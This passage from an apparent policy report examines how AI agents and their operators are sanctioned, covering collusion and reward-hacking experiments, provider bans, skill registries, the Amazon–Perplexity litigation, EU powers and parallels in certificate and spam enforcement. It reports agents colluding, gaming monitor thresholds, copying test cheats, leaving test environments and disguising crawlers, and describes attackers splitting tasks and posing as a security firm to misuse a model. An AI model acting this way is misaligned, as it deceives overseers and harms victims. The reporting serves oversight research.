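- Monitoring by a program that issued warnings, then fines, then suspensions. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm could not produce anything for a set number of rounds.

The agents received regular notices of where they stood and how to recover from a penalty. Each set of rules had 90 runs.

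| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The written ban made little difference to collusion overall, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more under the ban when playing against itself. Penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings.

The monitoring program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It issued at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs, and the first took effect around the fifth round on average. The agents faced a much higher chance of punishment than most people who register domain names for phishing.

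Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues derive a condition for deterrence with the same form as the one for deposits: the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size must be at least the extra profit from collusion. Their experiment is encouraging evidence that current models can respond to such incentives. It is weaker evidence that the models stopped trying to collude, because the program checked for specialisation and concentration, the same features the researchers used to grade the results. Agents could have learned to stay below the program's thresholds while limiting competition in other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this.

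Firms also could not enter or leave the market, so one facing a fine could not close down and return under another name. The experiment therefore left out what makes revocation weak in an open ecosystem. The companion paper *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues for controlling groups of agents through outside rules, monitoring and incentives as well as training. The experiment tests part of that proposal, which will be harder to apply where nobody controls who takes part.

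### Rejected cheating can still spread

A sanction can also affect agents that only see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using programming problems that had one faulty test, which correct code failed. Agents could submit honest code anyway or report the fault. Their instructions forbade writing code designed to get around the test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating.

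Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions, and 94% of those who saw that the system had accepted a cheat also cheated.

Vaid then tested whether rejecting the cheat would prevent this. An AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. A different agent then saw each cheat with the reviewer's decision, and 59 of these 172 agents (34%) went on to cheat. In experiments where Vaid planted the cheat, most agents copied it even though the record marked it as rejected.

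In one experiment, a stronger message in the record reduced copying from 96% to 68%. The message was that an audit had reversed the acceptance of the cheat and that its author had received a penalty. Because the reversal and the penalty were reported together, the experiment did not measure their separate effects.

Rejection may have failed because an agent whose honest code kept failing could still see in the record exactly how a teammate had passed the test. A rejected submission in Vaid's experiments also cost the agent no money and did not end its access, whereas a fine in the simulated market could take a whole round's profit. Vaid's results are therefore evidence against relying on visible rejection alone, but much weaker evidence of how well penalties on the agent itself would work.

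Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, a warning in the team's chat reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without.

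Most of the experiments used a single model, and not every model behaved this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. The rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

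Revoking an agent's credential would not remove the code, posts or messages the agent had left where other agents could read them. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record would stop it from spreading. On the open internet, the site that hosts the material would have to delete it, and an investigator might still need a copy as evidence.

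## Who punishes AI agents now

Most penalties against AI agents now come from companies that control something the agents use, such as their models, add-ons or the websites they visit. Courts and regulators have also begun to act, though more slowly. Whether an agent's operator gets a hearing depends mostly on who acts.

### Account bans by model providers

A company that runs a model can close the account an agent uses to send requests. It can see those requests and the model's answers, so it often has better evidence than outsiders. It may also have the customer's payment details, although these can be false.

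Anthropic described one such case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. The attackers split the work into small tasks that looked harmless and told the model it was working for a security firm. Anthropic investigated for about ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities. No single request would have revealed much, and the victims could not see the pattern of requests that provided the evidence.

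OpenAI said on 8 October 2026 that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). By then, news outlets had published or republished nearly 100 articles under the names of journalists the Iranian operators had invented, and banning the accounts could not remove those articles.

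Providers have the same reason as registrars not to warn a suspected criminal before acting. Customers of both companies can appeal a ban afterwards, but the company that imposed it also decides the appeal. Threat reports don't help much in judging how well this works, because companies choose which cases to describe and are unlikely to include their mistakes.

Bans cannot stop someone who has downloaded a model and runs it on their own computer. They also work poorly against resold access. A reseller can open many accounts and pass its customers' requests through them, so the provider sees the reseller's details and the mixed activity of several customers. Closing one account may cut off honest customers while the abuser continues through another. Unlike a registrar, the provider never agreed to take responsibility for what these resellers sell.

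### Malicious add-ons on ClawHub

OpenClaw agents can gain new abilities from add-ons called skills, which people share through a registry called ClawHub. Ruan counts more than 10,700 skills on ClawHub and 1,184 malicious ones in a single attack, ClawHavoc. In an early check of 2,857 skills, the security company Koi Security had found 341 malicious ones and attributed 335 of them to ClawHavoc. Many posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, and tricked people into installing software that stole their passwords.

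The operator of an agent with one of these skills is usually a victim, so shutting down the agent would punish the wrong person. ClawHub can instead act against the skill and its publisher.

In February 2026, ClawHub began letting users report suspicious skills and automatically hiding any skill reported by more than three people. It then added scans by VirusTotal, a malware-checking service owned by Google. ClawHub makes skills that pass available, puts a warning on suspicious ones, and blocks downloads of those that VirusTotal classes as malicious. Daily rescans can catch a skill that changes after approval.

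This is much faster than waiting for a person to review each complaint, but the publisher gets no hearing first. Four people with accounts could hide a competitor's skill by reporting it. Scans can miss harmful skills, as OpenClaw's developers acknowledged when they introduced scanning. A skill can consist largely of instructions in ordinary English, and a harmful instruction may contain nothing that a virus scanner recognises.

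Removing a skill from ClawHub prevents new downloads, but operators who already installed it must delete their own copies. The registry therefore needs a way to warn them.

Even an agent's account can be misleading evidence of who wrote a post. Ruan describes a data breach at Moltbook, the social network for agents, that exposed 1.5 million access tokens. A token works like a password for software, so anyone with one could have posted as somebody else's agent. A platform that banned an agent for such a post would punish an operator who had nothing to do with it.

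### Cloudflare takes Perplexity off its list

Cloudflare filters traffic for many websites. It keeps a list of "verified bots", which are automated visitors that identify themselves honestly and follow its rules. Website owners can choose to let these bots through, so losing verified status can affect a company's access to many unrelated sites at once.

On 4 August 2025, Cloudflare removed Perplexity, a company that makes an AI search engine, from the list. It published its evidence in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine had indexed and instructed all bots to stay away. When its staff asked Perplexity about these sites, the answers included details of their content. Cloudflare also reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests arrived from software posing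 as a Chrome browser. It gave its customers new rules to block that traffic.

Perplexity argued in its reply, *Agents or Bots? Making Sense of AI on the Open Web*, that an assistant fetching a page to answer someone's question differs from a crawler collecting pages in bulk. It also said that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it millions of requests from BrowserBase, an outside service that runs browsers in the cloud.

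This dispute is partly about facts that a neutral investigator could have checked, such as who sent the disguised requests, and partly about what the rule should be. Cloudflare's test shows that Perplexity obtained pages whose owner had told bots to keep out, but each time somebody had asked a question about those pages. If a user's request overrides the owner's instructions, the test proves little wrongdoing. Cloudflare wrote the rule, gathered the evidence and imposed the penalty. It also had a commercial interest, because it had recently launched a service that lets websites charge AI crawlers for access.

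### Amazon sues over Comet

Three months later, the central question in a lawsuit was whether a user's request is enough. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a guide to the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

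On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Perplexity held that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. It called Amazon's threat bullying in a blog post quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Amazon answered that trespassing with code was no more lawful than trespassing with a lockpick.

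Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the federal law required Amazon to prove that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do, and obtained information from it. Amazon also had to prove that it had lost at least $5,000 within a year.

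The case has gone through several rulings since then.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 March 2026 | District judge Maxine Chesney orders Perplexity to keep its agents out of customers' Amazon accounts |
| Mid-March 2026 | The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, pauses the order before it takes effect |
| 4 August 2026 | Three appeals judges cancel the order and send the case back |
| 18 August 2026 | Amazon asks the full appeals court to hear the matter again |
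| 10 September 2026 | The appeals court leaves the August ruling in place |
| 21 September 2026 | News breaks of Amazon's amended complaint |

Chesney accepted that customers had given the Assistant permission, but held that Amazon's permission was needed too. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook through users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Chesney also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes, however, that she considered the question a close one.

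The order never took effect because the appeals court suspended it during Perplexity's appeal, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### Who was using Amazon's computers?

The appeals judges began with how the Assistant works. It takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions such as where to click. The browser, running on the customer's computer, then contacts Amazon. According to the evidence before the judges, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly.

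The judges concluded that the customer, not the Assistant, was accessing Amazon. The law punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, and McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The Californian claim failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly, but it still applies to a person who gains or causes access.

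The judges also worried that a broad reading could make it a crime for customers to shop with an AI browser, because the same words apply in criminal cases. Courts are supposed to favour the defendant when a criminal law is unclear.

The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, and had raised security concerns that the judges found unconvincing. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes their view that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

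The ruling depends heavily on how Comet is built. Ropes & Gray and Cooley warn that the result could differ for an agent whose developer's servers contact the website directly, or one that acts with more autonomy. Many agents run in a company's data centre, so their developers cannot safely assume that this decision protects them. No court has yet had to decide who is accessing the site when an OpenClaw agent runs on somebody's home computer, but the ruling's reasoning would seem to make it the operator, even if the operator was asleep at the time.

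### Does the user's permission suffice?

The appeals court decided that Perplexity was probably not the one accessing Amazon, so it did not need to rule on whether Perplexity had authorisation. It did not say that a customer's permission is always enough, and it noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

Those terms may be a stronger basis for a lawsuit than hacking law. Ropes & Gray points to hiQ Labs, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles. The same appeals court had ruled that this was probably not hacking, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended in 2022 with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. hiQ had also used fake profiles, so its conduct differed somewhat from that of an agent shopping for a real customer.

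An Amazon customer who lets an agent into their account could therefore be breaking a contract even though the agent's developer has not broken hacking law. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published McCarthy's article on his blog, asks whether Amazon could now take legal action against its customers. He sees a problem with favouring either side, because people cannot research the terms of every website they visit, but a website that has clearly refused an agent has some claim to the law's support.

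Domain registrants also accept penalties in advance, but under common rules that ICANN's community helps to write, whereas each website writes its own terms for agents.

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's amended complaint now relies more on contract law than on hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If the accusation concerns whether those servers contact Amazon, it could undermine the factual basis of the August ruling. Every ruling so far has been about a temporary order, so the district court has yet to decide the case itself.

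### Amazon blocks Muse without a court

Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, Meta's assistant. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of Sunday 20 September 2026, without waiting for a court ruling. Customers who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating terms they had agreed to.

According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said when it launched Muse that the agent cannot see people's passwords, because they go into secure storage that it can use without reading. An independent technical expert could probably settle the disagreement about passwords, but Amazon did not need one to block Muse.

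Meta had a chance to respond to Amazon's request before the block, but the customers learned of the decision from the message. They were the operators, in the sense that Muse was acting for them. The penalty is fairly mild for them because they can still shop on Amazon themselves. A small company whose whole business depended on an agent using Amazon would lose much more.

Amazon also has a financial interest in keeping other companies' agents out. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025 and that its own shopping assistant, Rufus, brought in nearly $12 billion in additional annualised sales. Perplexity told the court that agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the adverts. Amazon has blocked dozens of outside agents, including ChatGPT.

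Amazon's security complaints may still be true, but customers can't easily tell whether Amazon is blocking an agent because it is dangerous or because it competes with Rufus. The judges' doubts about Amazon's evidence against Comet are a reason to be cautious about its complaints against Muse, even though Muse is a different product.

Blocking also works best against agents that identify themselves. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) describes Amazon adding a rule against "ChatGPT-User", the name under which ChatGPT fetches live information. Such a rule is easy to apply when an agent labels itself accurately, but Amazon argued in its complaint that it had to build new detection systems to filter out Comet. If websites use labels mainly to exclude agents, developers have a good reason not to label their agents.

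### The European Commission

The European Commission can act against the companies that supply general-purpose models, which most agents run on. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale in the European Union and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

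The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that it plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had left test environments. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts such testing outside the law, so the investigations could show how far the Commission's authority extends.

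Providers have better procedural protection under the EU's AI Act than under any of the private systems. The Act requires the Commission to give a company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before fining it, and the company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Unlike a website or a victim, the Commission can demand documents from the provider.

But these powers concern only a provider's duties, so the Commission could not use them to fine an individual operator who told an agent to harass a stranger. Restricting the sale of a model would also not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

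### Which cases nobody covers

The private companies act quickly and mostly judge their own cases. Courts and the Commission hear both sides, but neither has yet stopped an agent in the cases described here.

| Who acts | Whom they can reach | Speed | Hearing before the penalty | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Their account holders | About ten days in Anthropic's espionage case | Usually none | To the same company |
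| ClawHub | Publishers of skills | Automatic after a scan or enough reports | None | No independent body |
| Cloudflare | Bots visiting its customers' websites | As soon as it changes its rules | At Cloudflare's discretion | No independent body |
| Websites such as Amazon | Agents they can recognise | Immediate once they detect the agent | At the website's discretion; Meta received a request first | To the website, or by suing |
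| American courts | Defendants whom someone can identify and sue | Four months to the order against Comet, which never took effect | Yes, normally | To a higher court |
| European Commission | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | No completed case yet | Yes, before a fine | To the EU's Court of Justice |

An anonymous operator who runs a downloaded model at home is the hardest to stop, because the agent can move to another website when one bans it, or publish on a site the operator controls.

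Small losses between agents are another gap. Suppose one operator's agent pays another operator's agent $40 for data that never arrives. Because the agents dealt with each other directly, no marketplace has a record of the sale or an account to suspend. The model provider may have part of the conversation, but the buyer has no right to see it, and a lawsuit would cost far more than $40.

Several agents can also cause harm together even when none of them breaks a rule. If 500 operators each send an agent to ask one volunteer the same question, the volunteer gets 500 messages. Each provider might see only one polite request, and nobody has the job of combining the evidence.

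If several companies cut off an honest operator over the same mistake, such as a post made with a stolen token, the operator has no single place to appeal. Independent panels hear appeals of some decisions by social media companies, but none has authority over all the providers, registries and websites an agent might need.

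## Enforcement shared among many bodies: browsers, blocklists and appeal panels

The companies that ban AI agents mostly judge their own cases. Elsewhere on the internet, more organisations share the work. Each browser maker decides for its own users which issuers of website certificates to trust. Mail operators decide whether to act on somebody else's list of spammers. In the European Union, independent bodies review social media companies' decisions, but only the companies can reverse them.

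### How browsers police certificate issuers

A website certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real example.org and not an impostor. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each major browser maker runs a root programme that decides which authorities its software trusts. If a site's certificate does not lead back to a trusted authority, the visitor sees a security warning instead of the page.

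Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common requirements in the CA/Browser Forum. According to DigiCert's *Google Chrome and Mozilla to Distrust New Issuance of Entrust Certificates*, an authority must meet these requirements for browsers to trust it, and the root programmes receive regular audit reports. Each browser maker decides alone whether to remove an authority from its list of trusted authorities, and the forum has no power to do so.

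*Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) described problems that had persisted since 2020 at Entrust, one of the oldest certificate authorities. These had brought the company into conflict with Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and with other root programmes. A few hours after the article was published on 27 June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates.

Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) explains that Google stopped trusting Entrust's certificates because it had seen a six-year pattern of compliance failures, unmet promises to improve and no measurable progress after publicly disclosed incidents. Much of the argument took place on a public Mozilla mailing list. Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* quotes Google as saying that Entrust's first report on its failures fell short of the community's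 expectations, and that Entrust then got another chance to respond.

Entrust therefore knew the accusations and could answer them in front of its competitors and customers. That is more than most registrants get before a registrar suspends their domain. But no neutral panel weighed its answers, and the root programmes had no independent body that could hear an appeal. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) wrote for Entrust that the company was disappointed, but added, "We understand what led us here." This supports Google's account of the breaches but does not settle whether the penalty was proportionate.

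### A penalty that spared existing certificates

Google had Chrome continue to trust Entrust certificates logged up to 11 November 2024 until they expired, so Entrust customers' websites did not all stop working at once. Chrome identified these certificates by the signed timestamp that public logs return when a new certificate is added.

Google first planned to start blocking on 1 November, but moved the date to 12 November to match a major Chrome release. Website owners had about four and a half months' notice. They could also gain more time by renewing with Entrust just before the deadline, although they would eventually need a certificate from another authority. Google gave administrators a setting to simulate the block, so they could find out in advance which of their sites would fail.

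This shifted more of the harm to Entrust, which lost future sales, and away from customers who had done nothing wrong. Google could do this because it was concerned about whether Entrust would follow the rules in future. Criminals who stole an authority's signing keys might be able to forge certificates with old dates, so a browser maker would have much less reason to wait.

Other companies set their own dates. DigiCert, which competes with Entrust, lists 15 November as the last trusted date for Apple and 30 November for Mozilla. An Entrust certificate logged on 13 November would have failed in Chrome while Apple and Mozilla still accepted it. Chrome's decision did not bind every Google product either. The day after the announcement, a member of Gmail's security team wrote in CCADB Public's *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* (2024) that Gmail was still working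 out its response for a different kind of Entrust certificate, which lets companies display their logos next to their emails.

One objection to this system is that a few browser companies hold most of the power. A website owner cannot expect visitors to change browsers, so a certificate that fails in Chrome is nearly useless for a public site, whatever Apple and Mozilla decide. Google also runs its own certificate authority, so any other authority it removes from Chrome's list is a competitor.

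The public record makes it harder to abuse that power, because outsiders can check whether the alleged breaches took place. Apple and Mozilla reached the same result, but their agreement is only modest support for Google's decision. Website owners had to leave Entrust anyway once Chrome had acted, so the other browser makers had little to lose by following Google.

### How a spam blocklist works

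Spamhaus, a non-profit organisation, publishes lists of internet addresses that it associates with spam. When a message arrives, the receiving mail server can look up the sender's numerical address in these lists. If the address is listed, the company running the server decides whether to reject the message, move it to a spam folder or ignore the listing.

Spamhaus adds addresses to its blocklists on its own evidence, without a hearing. To get an address off the main blocklist, the network provider responsible for it generally has to request removal and show that it has dealt with the problem. This gives providers a reason to get rid of spammers, because a listing can affect their other customers. But an innocent business that shares an address with a spammer may have to wait for its provider to act, and can do little if the provider is slow.

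Mail operators can correct some mistakes themselves by allowing a particular sender through, or stop using a list that blocks too much legitimate mail. But people seldom complain about messages they never knew had been sent, which weakens this check.

### e360 v. Spamhaus

In 2006 the email marketing company e360 Insight and its owner, David Linhardt, sued Spamhaus in Illinois. Spamhaus, then based in Britain, had repeatedly put addresses connected with the company on its blocklist. e360 and Linhardt alleged defamation and interference with the company's existing and prospective business, according to Justia's *e360 Insight, Inc. v. Spamhaus Project* (2011).

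Spamhaus at first defended itself, according to Ripple's 2007 appeals court opinion in *E360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project*. It had the case moved to a federal court and filed an answer, but a month later it withdrew the answer, and its lawyers withdrew too. With nobody opposing e360, the trial judge entered a default judgment for $11,715,000 and a permanent injunction.

The amount came from Linhardt's own affidavit. Justia's *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The* lists $2,465,000 for three cancelled contracts and $9,250,000 for lost work with prospective customers. Spamhaus rejoined the case after e360 began trying to collect the money.

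The appeals court upheld the default in 2007 but threw out the damages and the injunction. FindLaw's *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007) explains that the affidavit alone did not establish the losses with reasonable certainty. The lower court reconsidered and awarded $27,002, which the appeals court reduced to $3 in September 2011.

The judges had lost patience with e360 by then. One of them, Richard Posner, called the lawsuit "totally irresponsible litigation" (quoted in Balasubramani, *Seventh Circuit Awards e360 a Whopping $3 in Damages Against Spamhaus*). Spamhaus (2011) called the result a victory.

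Spamhaus won only on damages. Because it had defaulted, no court decided whether it had been right to list e360, so the case is poor evidence that blocklist publishers are safe from liability. The case also left open whether an American court had power over a British organisation that published a list online. Spamhaus had raised that objection and then dropped it, and the appeals court held that it was too late to revive it. A publisher in Spamhaus's position would have done better to contest jurisdiction from the start than to withdraw partway through the case.

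The case also shows how separating a decision from its enforcement can complicate a complaint. Spamhaus could answer that it only published information and that mail operators chose to block the messages, and an operator could answer that it had relied on Spamhaus. The sender's mail stays blocked until at least one of them changes its decision.

### Appeals against social media companies in the EU

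Social media companies fairly often reverse a decision when users contest it. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports European Commission figures showing that users had contested 165 million decisions through companies' internal procedures, and that the companies had reversed about 30% of them.

Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users an outside review as well. It covers people whose posts or accounts a company has restricted, and people who reported a post that the company left up. European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* sets out how the system works:

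- A regulator in the country where a body is established certifies it for up to five years, and can revoke the certificate if the body stops meeting the conditions.
- The body must have relevant expertise and be independent of both platforms and users. Its members' pay cannot depend on who wins.
- Certification in one country is valid throughout the EU, and users can choose any body that handles their language and type of dispute.
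- Decisions do not bind either side, but both must engage with the body in good faith. Users can still go to court.

The EU had eleven out-of-court dispute bodies by September 2026, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). All were free for users, and the platforms paid whether they won or lost. Freshfields, a law firm, notes an exception for users who clearly act in bad faith, and says a body's fees may not exceed its actual costs.

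Users submit complaints to Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, through an online form. If a complaint is eligible, the centre asks the platform for the disputed content. Its reviewers then decide whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. If the platform does not send the content within 30 days, the centre can make a "default decision" in the user's favor without judging the case.

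Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) records the following decisions for the year to March 2026, which took an average of 65 days.

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| For the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |
| Platform's decision overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Platform's decision upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |

The centre thus disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could review. That share has since risen to about three-quarters, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), which covers October 2025 to September 2026, when the centre received 43,000 disputes. A change in the mix of cases may explain part of the increase. By March 2026 fraud and scams had become the largest category of eligible disputes, and the centre had overruled platforms in 80% of its first 45 decisions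 about suspected scams they had left up.

These percentages do not measure how often platforms make wrong decisions, because users submit the decisions they object to, and some campaign groups search for hateful posts and submit them in large numbers.

### Closed accounts rarely get a review

Independent review works worst for people who have lost their accounts. By the end of March 2026, the centre had received more than 5,000 eligible complaints about suspensions, but it could review fewer than 150 because platforms had not supplied enough material for the rest. It overturned 35% of the suspensions it reviewed, well below its rate for other disputes. In the other cases, a default decision gives the user a formal win but no finding on whether they broke a rule.

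Some platforms argue that these suspensions fall outside Article 21 because they punish behaviour, while the law covers decisions about information users share. ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), written by the dispute bodies, says this argument has excluded thousands of cases. It objects that platforms count repeated posting of forbidden content as "behaviour", and often send standard refusals with no details of the case.

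The bodies' objection is convincing where a suspension resulted from particular posts, because a reviewer can examine those posts. But the bodies accept that some conduct is out of scope, including spreading malware and trying to break into other people's accounts. Both are among the more serious things an AI agent might do.

YouTube has given another reason for withholding material. In October 2025, *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reported its complaint that the Appeals Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data. YouTube and the Appeals Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun to send content. This suggests that the privacy problem was real but solvable.

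### Whether platforms comply

Compliance varies widely between companies. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, checks what happens after its decisions. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that the final outcome matched User Rights' decision in almost 90% of cases at TikTok but about 13% at Meta's platforms, including cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform. Complainants got what they had asked for 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta.

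Some of the people reporting these figures work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that its decisions deserve more respect. But the gap between TikTok and Meta is hard to attribute to that interest, since the same body measured both.

The Appeals Centre has less complete information but describes a similar problem. It reviewed more than 1,000 decisions after three organisations sent it complaints about hate speech. It disagreed with the platforms in 68% of these cases but knew of only a handful in which a platform had carried out the centre's decision.

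Hughes (2026), who runs the Appeals Centre, argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that appeal decisions matter even when a platform ignores them. Hughes notes that regulators can use them to see where a company repeatedly fails, and that the Digital Services Act lists carrying them out as one way for the largest platforms to reduce risks. That may lead to better moderation later, but it does little for a user waiting to get an account back.

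The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, written for the European Commission and published on 13 November 2026, was more cautious. It concluded that the system works but depends on clearer law, more consistent procedures and good-faith cooperation. The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was collecting evidence for a wider evaluation of the Act.

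### Free complaints and who pays for them

The original plan was for users to risk some money. Sullivan and colleagues describe an experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, who simulated content moderation in a laboratory game. Adding an outside dispute procedure made the platform's decisions more accurate. However, the procedure's decisions were binding, and complainants paid a significant fee, which they recovered from the platform only if they won.

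The final law dropped the binding decisions and made a small user fee optional. Competition then removed the fee, because users choose which body to use and have little reason to pick one that charges. The Appeals Centre announced a €5 fee but never collected it, and Hungary abolished its fee of about €10 in March 2026.

Sullivan and colleagues argue that the system now rewards bodies for handling many cases instead of deciding them well. They are affiliated with a partnership of platforms that would save money if fewer people complained. But the incentive they describe is real, and providers of trademark panels face a similar one because they also depend on complainants choosing them.

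The case for bringing back fees is weaker. User Rights received 8,749 complaints and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible, but about half of those rejections concerned the unclear limits of Article 21. With a fee, users would pay for misunderstanding limits that even the platforms and dispute bodies disagree about. Clearer eligibility rules would deal with that problem without discouraging people who have little money.

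### Capture, mistakes and the chance to leave

| | Browser root programmes | Spam blocklists | EU dispute bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Each browser maker | The list's publisher | The body the user chooses |
| Who carries out the decision | The same browser maker, in its own software | Each mail operator | The platform, if it agrees |
| Who bears most of the cost of a mistake | The issuer and its customers | The sender and the people who miss its mail | The user, or whoever a wrongly restored post harms |
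| Can the punished party go elsewhere? | Not in practice, if a major browser rejects it | It can change address, but cannot choose the list | The user can choose another body or a court, but still needs the platform to act |

The risk of capture is most obvious in the browser system, because a few companies both judge issuers and control access to the public. A captured blocklist would do less damage if mail operators dropped it, though they would first have to notice the problem.

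Dispute bodies depend on platforms for their fees and on users for their cases, so they face pressure from both. The centre also has a personal link to Meta, because Hughes was the founding director of the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its decisions. The centre's frequent decisions against Meta are evidence that this link has not brought the company favourable treatment, but they do not rule out a bias towards users, who could take their next complaint to another body.

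Competition between enforcers also gives the punished party only limited protection. Mail operators can switch blocklists, but a sender has no say in which list an operator uses. Users can take a dispute to any of several bodies, but a decision in their favour still goes back to the platform that closed the account.

An offender can also escape a sanction too easily by taking a new identity. A spammer can rent a new internet address within minutes, much as a phisher can buy another domain name. A certificate authority would find this harder, because a new one has to pass audits and persuade each browser maker to add it. Chrome's sanction was effective partly because Entrust could not quickly get back onto the list under another name.

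## The contest to run the .agent domain

One of the applicants to run .agent, a proposed top-level domain for AI agents, promises to check who is registering each name. Without such checks, a banned operator can easily return under a new name. If this applicant wins, .agent could be the closest thing so far to a live trial of domain-style accountability for agents. Nobody can register a .agent name yet, and ICANN is unlikely to settle the contest before 2027.

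### Thirteen applicants

ICANN took applications for new top-level domains from 30 April to 12 August 2026, in its first round since 2012, and published them on 7 October. According to CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs*, ICANN's list of competing applications showed 13 for .agent, more than for .agi and .asi combined. Some press reports gave other numbers, including ten in *谷歌、Meta 等公司竞逐申请 .agent 域名* (杨, 2026) on the Chinese site DoNews.

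The field may have shrunk since then, because applicants could switch to a replacement name they had chosen in advance. CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation* reported on 17 November that, across the whole round, applicants had switched names on 152 applications and withdrawn another nine.

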